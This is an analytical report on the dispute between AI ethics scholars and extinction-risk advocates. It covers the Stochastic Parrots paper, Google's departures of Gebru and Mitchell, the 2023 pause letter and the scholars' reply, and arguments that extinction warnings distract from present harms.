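# AI ethics scholars' charges of co-optation against warnings of human extinction from AI

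## The two camps and the meaning of co-optation

Since 2023, prominent scholars of AI ethics have argued that people who warn of human extinction from artificial intelligence are helping the companies that build it, knowingly or not. These critics include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They believe the warnings exaggerate what the technology can do and draw attention away from the harm it already causes. They also object that some people who issue the warnings borrow the critics' own research and causes. Those who warn of extinction mostly reply that the danger is real regardless of who benefits from talk of it, and that the world can attend to more than one problem.

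The dispute reached a wide audience in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the tension to several years earlier.

### Two fields

Here, AI ethics means research and advocacy on bias, labor, surveillance, accountability and other social harms of AI systems. AI safety means research and advocacy on keeping AI reliable and under control, much of it motivated by fear of catastrophe. Both names can mislead. Bristow and colleagues point out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, a discriminatory policing system is not a safety matter for the people the police stop. Reserving "ethics" for the first camp obscures the fact that wanting to protect future generations is also an ethical position. Bristow and colleagues also regard the picture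 of two opposed camps as a caricature, because many people hold views from both and members of each camp disagree with one another.

A typical AI ethics study is Joy Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. They were already on sale, the people they failed were identifiable, and there were companies to hold responsible. Other researchers study the low-paid workers who label training data, or the electricity and water that data centers consume. The field grew out of work on algorithmic fairness, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other.

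AI safety has older roots in control theory. By 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was writing about machines that pursue a goal their makers did not quite intend. The field's present form owes a good deal to a community that took up the subject to prevent human extinction. Researchers in the field ask, for instance, whether a system that scores well in training has learned the intended goal or only something similar, and whether people could still correct or switch off a system more capable than they are.

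Many of them came to these questions through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so a small cut in the chance of extinction could outweigh a large benefit to people today. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, spread this reasoning among donors and students. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres count both among the seven ideologies they call TESCREAL. But one can fear extinction without being a longtermist, since someone who expects uncontrollable AI within twenty years has reason enough to oppose it for the sake of people already living.

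Bristow and colleagues find real differences in values behind the caricature of the two camps. AI ethics gives priority to the people who bear most of a society's burdens, while AI safety leans toward benefiting the greatest number, including future people. They also identify a plainer disagreement about fact. People in AI safety generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This disagreement is probably the source of much of the mutual suspicion. People who consider a danger close to imaginary naturally wonder why wealthy and well-informed people keep talking about it, and commercial interest is an obvious explanation.

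### Organizations and money

Two organizations on the ethics side recur in the dispute. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 to do independent research that starts from the needs of communities. The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker started at New York University in 2017, studies the power of large technology companies and pushes for rules to limit it. Among extinction-risk advocates, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, campaigns on extreme risks from technology and published the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, organized a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

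Charitable foundations such as Ford and MacArthur funded DAIR's start, and universities employ many of the field's scholars. Technology companies have also funded the field by hiring ethics researchers and sponsoring their conferences. Gebru now wants that corporate funding to end. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), she listed the source of funding first among the things American science must change, and said "the incentive needs to be decoupled from corporations or the military."

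AI safety has relied on fewer, richer donors. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the field's largest charitable funder. It distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AI companies also employ many safety researchers. Some donors have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led the first large investment round in Anthropic.

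Ethics scholars complain that this money has made the other camp better organized and better at recruiting students and placing sympathizers in government. Bristow and colleagues record that some people in AI safety deny any such imbalance. The comparison depends a good deal on what one counts. For example, a tally of AI ethics grants will not include a sociologist on a university salary who studies facial recognition.

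### The Stochastic Parrots paper

The wariness of several of these scholars is tied to the history of one paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Four authors submitted it in October 2020 to a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to Sánchez García and Gasser in *Stochastic Parrots*. The paper asked whether language models, systems that learn to predict text from the text around it, could be too big. There was reason to ask, because the models were growing quickly. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. A year later, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes. By early 2021, Google's Switch-C had passed 1.5 trillion parameters.

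Bender and colleagues first objected to the environmental harm of training large models and to who suffers it. They cited an estimate that training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for the average person. That figure includes an automated search through many possible designs, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary training run. By the same estimates, training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across America. But their argument about fairness does not depend on the high figure. They asked whether people in the Maldives, most of which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language.

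The training data raised a different problem. Even a very large sample of the internet does not represent humanity well, because young people and people in rich countries are overrepresented online, and the methods for collecting and filtering text narrow the range further. A model trained on this data picks up the outlook and prejudices of dominant groups. The size of the dataset makes this harder to correct, because nobody can document what is in it.

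The title refers to the authors' claim that a language model manipulates the form of language without understanding it. They argued that readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would with a person, and so overrate the machine. They recommended that developers weigh environmental and financial costs before starting, collect only as much data as they could document, and pursue research that did not depend on larger models.

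These harms come from decisions people make about size, data and money, and they don't require a machine that escapes human control. Hype is one of the harms, so a warning that language models may lead to human extinction can easily sound like more hype to someone who holds this view.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including an account of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google responded that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her, and Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) also reports that the company dismissed her for writing the paper. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the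 authors had not allowed enough time for internal review and had ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient.

Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, lost her job in February 2021. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company. According to press reports at the time, she had been searching her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. When Bender and colleagues presented the paper that March, its byline included "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender's slides for a talk the same year, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021), credited Mitchell under her real name, along with three collaborators whom the byline left out.

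Whichever account of the departures is right, the company hired well-known critics, gave them a team and a title, and then tried to keep its name off their criticism. Bristow and colleagues describe a grievance, shared by several scholars, that companies penalized people for raising present harms and that some of those companies now fund work on AI safety concerns, or at least voice them.

### Ethics washing

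Critics already used the term "ethics washing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for companies' adoption of the language of ethics and little else. A company publishes principles, endows a research center or appoints an advisory board. These measures cost it little and don't bind it, but it can cite them when legislators consider rules that would. Google announced an external ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of the members. That spring the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term to the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He had helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never permit, but the group, which had many industry members, softened the prohibitions into "concerns".

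The accusation only partly fits Google's ethical AI team. Mitchell, Gebru and others had proposed "model cards", short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people, and Google and much of the industry adopted the format. So the critics inside Google did achieve something, but they could not get a say in whether the company should build ever larger models. People who had experienced this, or had seen it happen to colleagues, had reason to be suspicious the next time a powerful institution began to use their vocabulary.

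### What co-optation means

The classic study of co-optation is the sociologist Philip Selznick's 1949 work on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the American South. He defined co-optation as absorbing new elements into an organization's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz 1964, *Philip Selznick*). The Authority had brought the region's agricultural colleges and their allies into its farm program. This won it local protection, but these groups then steered the program toward the interests of better-off farmers. Co-optation can thus change the organization that uses it. Selznick therefore distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders get visible positions without much power, from informal co-optation, in which they get real power without a visible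 position.

William Gamson approached the matter from the challengers' side. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) he followed 53 American groups that had challenged some established power between 1800 and 1945. He judged each on two counts, which Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, sets out. Did its antagonists come to accept the group as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests? And did the people it spoke for gain new advantages? Together the answers give four outcomes:

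| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Preemption | Collapse |

In Gamson's grid, co-optation is acceptance without advantages. The rest of this report uses that grid as its standard, although Gebru, Bender and their colleagues do not invoke it and some of them might well reject it. Selznick's definition is harder to apply because it includes a purpose, averting a threat, and the two camps cannot agree about purposes. It is easier to check whether a critic's demands were met.

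Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, reviews several objections to Gamson's study. One is that Gamson did not separate what a group objectively gained from what its members believed they had gained. Another is that he treated the groups as independent, when the success of one may depend on the fate of another. This objection applies directly to the two camps, which compete for the same legislators and journalists. Cause can also be hard to establish. In 1995 Shell abandoned a plan to sink an oil platform after Greenpeace called for a boycott, and Giugni notes that even in so clear a case a third party might have been responsible.

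Co-optation can also happen without anyone planning it. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) examines American community mediation, which began in the late 1970s as an alternative to slow and expensive courts. Over the next quarter century, it became an established institution, and its growing ties with the court system co-opted it to varying degrees.

### Two separate charges

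People on both sides tend to conflate two accusations. The first is that company executives use talk of extinction to advertise their products or influence regulation. The second is that campaigners engage in appropriation, the form of co-optation in which one group uses another's work or causes for its own ends. Critics say that extinction-risk advocates cite research on bias, or speak up for exploited data workers, to broaden support for a program that does nothing to reduce bias or help those workers.

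The charge against executives can be true while the charge against campaigners is false. The head of an AI company may sign a warning because it makes the product sound formidable, while a campaigner who signs the same warning and also condemns biased hiring software may be sincere about the software. Conversely, a campaign might quote ethics scholars purely for tactical reasons while the companies wish everyone would stop mentioning extinction, since the subject invites regulation. Investors like Tallinn, who fund the campaigners and own part of a company, make the two accusations easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. Companies can be judged by what they lobby for and how they sell, and campaigners by what they gave the scholars beyond a mention, whether money, a share in decisions, or support for the scholars' own demands.

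Gamson's grid also fits the two cases differently. He had in mind challengers facing an antagonist who could grant what they wanted. Extinction-risk advocates cannot set data workers' wages or decide whether police use facial recognition, so the fair test is whether they used what influence they had. In the case of the companies, the industry may have accepted the extinction-risk advocates themselves without granting their main demand. Executives have hired them and signed their statements while continuing to train larger models.

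## The 2023 pause letter and the reply from the scholars it cited

A bridging gesture is a public act, such as a citation, an endorsement or an invitation, by which extinction-risk advocates acknowledge present harms. One of the best documented is a footnote to the opening sentence of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The footnote cites the Stochastic Parrots paper first. The paper's authors publicly rejected the letter within days, so the gesture failed.

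### What the institute asked for

The letter is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. It reached the press about a week later. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while other AI research continued. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the developers did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

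Much of the letter's argument consists of four questions: whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and falsehood; automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones; develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them; and risk losing control of civilization. AI ethics scholars also study propaganda and jobs, while nonhuman minds and loss of control are classic AI safety concerns. The institute listed all four together and concluded that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

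Its policy list had seven items:

- new regulators for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other records of origin, to tell synthetic media from real
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

A regulator worried about biased hiring software could use several of these, but the letter contains nothing about bias, discrimination, pollution or the people who label training data. Torres complained in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that it "says nothing about social justice."

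The threshold also drew criticism. The pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so GPT-4 would have stayed on sale and no system then in use would have been affected. Gebru made this point on Twitter, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. She added, sarcastically, that traumatized and badly paid African workers and "massive data theft" apparently counted as human flourishing. Reporters had recently described how contractors in Kenya read graphic material for OpenAI at very low wages. A supporter of the pause could answer that its purpose was to prevent future dangers and that other laws should deal with GPT-4. This describes the proposal fairly, but Gebru was objecting to roughly that approach.

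### Checking the citation

The letter begins, "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity." The institute added that extensive research had shown this, and listed twelve works alphabetically in a footnote, so Bender's name comes first. Most are about AI that escapes human control, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's own *Life 3.0*. A few deal with the language models of the time or their likely effect on jobs. The institute also cited interviews with the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind as evidence that the top laboratories acknowledged the risks.

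The paper supports only the half of the sentence about risk. Bender and colleagues argue that large language models pose serious risks. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison has quoted on his blog, they come close to the institute's tone, warning that applications built to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms."

The paper does, however, contain an argument against the words "human-competitive intelligence." Language models had been scoring high on tests meant to measure language understanding, but Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place." They cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions and showed that the models had been relying on them. They also argued on theoretical grounds that a model trained only on text has access to the forms of language but not to the meanings paired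 with them. They counted enthusiasm for such scores among the risks because it drew researchers away from other ways of building language technology.

One can still defend the citation by reading the sentence loosely. Suppose that GPT-4, a large language model, does have human-competitive intelligence. Then the paper's reasons to think large language models risky are also reasons to think a human-competitive system risky, whatever the paper's authors would call that system. Similarly, a newspaper can report that a neighbor saw the burglar leave, even if the neighbor thought he was a plumber.

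This defense does not quite work. The institute wrote that AI systems were "now becoming" human-competitive, and cited two documents about GPT-4 for this, one by researchers at Microsoft and the other by OpenAI. The Stochastic Parrots paper was two years old and dealt with earlier models. More importantly, several of the risks in the paper depend on the machine's lack of understanding, because people are harmed when they trust fluent text from a system with no grasp of meaning. If the system does understand, one needs a different argument for those risks.

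None of this depends on whether the description of GPT-4 was correct, because a cited source can fail to support a claim that is true. "Human-competitive" is a much easier claim to defend now than it was in March 2023, since models have improved a great deal.

The sentence's grammar ties the cited scholars to this premise. Its main claim is that the systems pose a risk, but it describes them as intelligent along the way, and a reader is likely to accept that description without examining it. Anyone who agrees about the risk then seems to have agreed about the intelligence as well. Because a single footnote holds twelve works, a reader also cannot tell which of them supports which claim. The letter thus presented scholars who had warned that such descriptions mislead the public as if they supported one.

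Gebru complained more harshly that the people behind the letter had cited the paper but "basically say the opposite of what we say," according to Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023). In a post that the news site ForkLog reproduced, she said that one of the biggest harms the paper describes comes from claiming that language models have human-competitive intelligence. "Opposite" is fair to the letter's premise about intelligence but too strong for the letter as a whole. Further down, the institute called for "stepping back from the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models." The four authors had objected to the same race in 2021, so their paper would have been a natural citation there.

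Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He added that a citation did not mean that the people cited endorsed the letter, or that the institute endorsed everything they thought. This rule is reasonable, but under it the citation was a mistake, because the authors reject the sentence they were cited for.

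Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut who had co-written another of the twelve works, also objected. She and her co-author had argued that AI already in use could affect people's decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other threats to human existence. She told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make those risks worse, so she was disputing the letter's premise as well. Hendrycks, whose work the institute also cited, stood by the letter. The institute did not change the footnote, and in 2026 the paper still headed the list on the institute's page, which by then showed 31,810 signatures.

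### The reply of March 31

Bender had responded first, on her own, in a March 29 thread that went through the letter paragraph by paragraph. She called it a "hot mess" that was "just dripping with AI hype." In a passage that Vice quotes, she wrote that the risks of language models had "never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the natural environment and the information people rely on.

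She agreed with more of the letter than her tone suggests. She was glad that the institute had asked about propaganda, and she supported watermarking and liability, provided the liability fell clearly on people and corporations. She disagreed about public research money, preferring to fund fields outside computer science that study how these systems affect people.

Two days later Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell published a joint statement through DAIR. On March 17 DAIR had hosted an online event for the second anniversary of their "Stochastic Parrots" paper, according to DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day Reading List*.

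The four began by agreeing with a number of the letter's recommendations, some of which they said they had proposed in 2021, and gave watermarking as an example. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They thought such language was itself harmful. In their view, readers who hear of "powerful digital minds" imagine a sentient being behind the text, so they trust what a chatbot tells them and hold the machine responsible for what its makers did. They had made this argument in the 2021 paper that the letter cited. It works well against "digital minds," which the institute used as a plain description of what laboratories were already deploying, but less well against the questions about being outnumbered or losing control, since one can ask those without overrating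 any existing product.

The scholars also objected to the letter's source. In a paragraph that the digital-ethics writer Per Axbom reproduced, they said they were not surprised by such a letter from a longtermist organization. They described the institute as generally aligned with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Elsewhere in the statement, they called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms, as quoted in The Servitor's *AI Ethics and Actions Beyond the Hype*.

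This objection is a weak reason to reject the pause. The letter does not appeal to trillions of future people, and a loss of control would hurt people already alive. The objection does more to explain the letter's emphasis, since an organization founded to prevent extreme risks is likely to write about the loss of civilization and overlook wages in Nairobi.

The four scholars wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They had reason to object to the institute's letter, which described machines as flooding information channels and AI as causing harm and political disruption. But the institute also asked for legal liability and blamed laboratories for racing one another, so the two sides disagreed less about responsibility than their language suggested. The institute did not specify who should pay for "AI-caused harm," which a liability law would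 have to do.

The four scholars were just as opposed to the idea that society should "adapt" to AI. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they saw the race toward larger models as a set of decisions driven by profit and denied that its path was fixed. Supporters of a pause must also assume that the path can be changed. The two groups disagreed over who should decide, and about what. The four did not want to adjust to whatever a few privileged people chose to build.

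DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls instead for regulation that focuses on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. It says companies should have to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media. The four scholars wanted lawmakers to address the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also wanted the people most affected, including the workers who filter AI systems' output, to have a say in decisions about those systems.

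Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought the institute had treated questionable ideas as given and so set priorities that benefited its supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

### The institute's answer

The Future of Life Institute responded to its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It had a workable answer to Mitchell's question about the threshold. Most researchers, it said, regard the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some amount. It was less confident about hype than it had been in the letter. It assumed that AI could match the best humans at almost any task, and sooner than many had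 expected, but conceded that it might be wrong.

Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, the institute answered "Absolutely not." It named discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labor, weaponization and environmental damage, and it thanked the scholars who work to expose them, though not by name. It also listed measures it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act and proposed liability directive, a risk-management framework from the American standards agency, and action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, against misleading claims about AI. These measures matter more than the thanks because they show that the institute used its influence on rules that also cover existing systems. The table compares what the four authors wanted with what the institute offered in the letter and what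 it added nine days after the letter's date.

| The four authors' demand | Pause letter | Institute's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear marking of synthetic media | Watermarking and records of origin | Nothing new |
| Builders accountable for harm | Liability for "AI-caused harm" | Support for the EU's liability directive |
| Disclosure of training data and model design | Audits and a wish for "transparent" systems, but no duty to disclose | Nothing new |
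| An end to exploitative labor practices | Nothing | Harm to labor acknowledged, but no demand |

In Gamson's terms, this falls between a full response and co-optation. The institute treated the scholars as authorities and shared some of their aims, but it had probably held those aims anyway. On labor, where the scholars wanted something the institute had not already proposed, they got only a mention. The institute wrote its paragraph on bias, labor and the environment only after the complaint, and did not discuss the disputed citation there. The charge that it ignored present harms would have been much harder to make if that paragraph had been in the letter itself.

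There is also no sign that the institute consulted the four scholars before publishing the letter. The institute says its staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories saw the letter only when they were asked to sign. The institute may have meant the citation as a gesture of goodwill or simply as a reference. Either way, if it had emailed Bender or Gebru, it would have learned what was wrong with the sentence.

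### The Musk Foundation's money

Elon Musk's signature contributed a good deal to suspicion of the letter. Musk had helped found OpenAI, left it on poor terms in 2018, and set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. He gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and the Musk Foundation gave it €3,531,696, or about $4.2 million, in 2021. PC Gamer called the foundation the institute's largest listed donor. Reuters first described it as the primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor."

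The correction matters because the institute's wealth came from another source. Its endowment stood at about $666 million in 2021, nearly all of it from a gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. The Musk Foundation's gift that year was well under one percent of that sum, so the institute did not need to write letters to please Musk. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, and called the idea that it was meant to slow his competitors "quite hilarious." Musk may well have signed for commercial reasons, but that would be little evidence of why the institute wrote the letter or why thousands of others signed it.

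### Ethics scholars who signed

Some scholars in the field did sign the letter, including Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol; Raja Chatila, who works on the ethics of technology in Paris; and Peter Asaro, a media scholar at the New School in New York. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who studies how automation affects workers, also signed, as did Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Rotenberg's organization asked the FTC that same week to stop new releases of GPT, so he supported a pause in training while also challenging a company's current products.

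Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of language models, spent much of a day on Twitter defending his signature on the letter. When one user suggested that the signatories were white men unconcerned with present problems, he replied that he had repeatedly called for attention to how existing systems "perpetuate past bias," the Mail & Guardian reports.

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they wrote to 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. By their account, a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted companies to slow down, regulators to act and the public to pay attention. The sample is small and self-selected, and the students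 made a particular effort to reach people at MIT, so we can't extend that majority to the tens of thousands who signed later. The responses still show that some people signed without fearing extinction.

Some of these people's concerns resembled those of the four authors. Winfield was angry that content moderators in poor countries earn a tiny fraction of what Meta's own employees do and get no psychological support for the disturbing material they view. He also objected to building ever more complex AI during a climate emergency, and to large companies making fortunes from publicly funded research. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Struckman and Kupiec that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people must deal with the "clear and present danger." He worried about polarization, fraud and lost jobs.

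The critics also differed among themselves. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter was full of hype and would make present harms harder to tackle. Yet he also called its concerns "valid long-term concerns" in a post quoted by Vice, though he objected to how others had used them. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged."

Winfield and Gebru could agree about the treatment of the workers but disagree about the letter. Winfield thought publicity about the dangers of AI would bring in regulators, who could then deal with the problems he cared about. Gebru and her three co-authors thought this kind of publicity would send regulators after the wrong problems. Both views are predictions about politics, and neither follows from a person's views on bias or labor.

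Many signatories accepted much that they did not believe for the sake of that publicity. Vardi "disagreed with almost every line." Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the main names on the list would give the letter an impact. Their signatures tied them to premises they rejected, much as the footnote tied Bender and her three co-authors to them. But Vardi and Baeza-Yates had read the letter and decided that the publicity justified signing, while Bender and her co-authors were never given a choice.

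## The charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many critics have the same fear about extinction warnings in general that Gebru and her co-authors had about the pause letter. They argue that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. This is a claim about the warnings' effects, so it could be true or false whether or not the people who give them intend to distract.

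The classic statement of this charge is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, published a month after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. The editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." They compared such warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that distracts from the real issues. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine suited technology firms, because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry." Price (2024) quotes these passages in *Big bang, low bar* to answer them.

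Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that AI companies are saying "look over here" while environmental destruction and labor exploitation go on, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

### Where attention could run out

One topic can crowd out another only if they compete for something scarce. If an institution has a fixed total of hours, pages or dollars and devotes ten more to extinction risk, it must devote ten fewer to other topics, including present harms. The distraction argument therefore holds only if the total grows little or not at all when extinction risk gets more, and if a good part of the loss falls on present harms. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased software, but might instead drop one about interest rates.

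There is no obvious limit to how much a person can worry, and someone who reads that a technology might kill everyone could easily become more suspicious of it in general. News space is limited, but editors can give AI more of it, as they did after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Legislators' time is harder to expand because a committee can hold only so many hearings, but one bill can address both extinction and present harms. Research money is fixed within a given program or foundation, but a donor who pays for research on uncontrollable AI might otherwise have bought malaria nets rather than funded studies of facial recognition.

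Testing the distraction argument also requires estimating what would have happened without the warnings. Even if spending to address present harms doubled after 2023, it might have tripled without them. The trend in spending alone therefore can't prove or refute the argument.

### Huw Price's answer to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. The first version of Price and Connelly's reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), is dated July 22, 2023, within weeks of the editorial.

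Price thinks *Nature*'s editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. A criminal court risks acquitting guilty people because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten humanity. Some leading researchers put the danger from AI far higher than that, so he considers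 it reckless to dismiss them as fearmongers.

This answers the charge of fearmongering well but does little to answer the charge of distraction. It shows that an unlikely danger can deserve attention, but not that this attention takes nothing away from other problems, and Price concedes that time and money are finite. He replies that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, so concentrating on either alone would be "tying one hand behind our back." *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) likewise argues that one can take doomsday seriously and still talk about present harms.

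Price's rule also leaves open how much attention a danger should get. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction easily meets his threshold, but it could justify anything from funding a single research institute to devoting most of the world's AI policy spending to the risk.

### Lennard and Marcus in September 2026

The argument returned in September 2026, after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk joined calls to slow AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms." Setting aside what the executives believe, she pointed out that they spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against AI's existing harms, with mass opposition to data centers and bans on AI in classrooms.

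The timing also fits her argument poorly. Prominent people had been warning of extinction for more than three years by then, and a mass movement against data centers formed anyway. The movement might have formed sooner without the warnings, or executives may have revived the warnings because of the movement. But what Lennard describes looks more like an attempt at distraction than a successful one.

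Four days earlier, Marcus (2026) had made a similar-sounding claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but his argument is more about money than attention. He was responding to a television interview with Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus wrote that AI is already causing harm and that the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse." He thinks that each warning leads investors to put in billions more, and that a decade of warnings has therefore made the leading companies richer and more powerful. That could happen even if nobody lost interest in bias or pollution, so his argument is closer to the charge that extinction warnings advertise the product. Marcus lists the pause letter, which he had signed and defended, among the campaigners'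 successes at getting publicity.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, described the distraction charge as the theory that every inch of newspaper space about human extinction leaves an inch less for plagiarism and water use. He rejected this and two other theories about the AI companies' motives as "clearly false." He pointed out that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the executives had voiced the same fears before they had companies to promote. This is evidence about whether the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't answer the distraction charge, because sincere warnings take up as much newspaper space as cynical ones.

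### The argument in premises

Most of these exchanges took place in newspapers and on blogs. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the argument formally. They drew on the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and press interviews with critics such as Gebru. They meant to reconstruct a plausible line of thought, not any one critic's position. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. Their version runs as follows:

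1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
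3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

They agree that investment has soared. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and also made people worry about where the technology was going. They add that more investment could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones.

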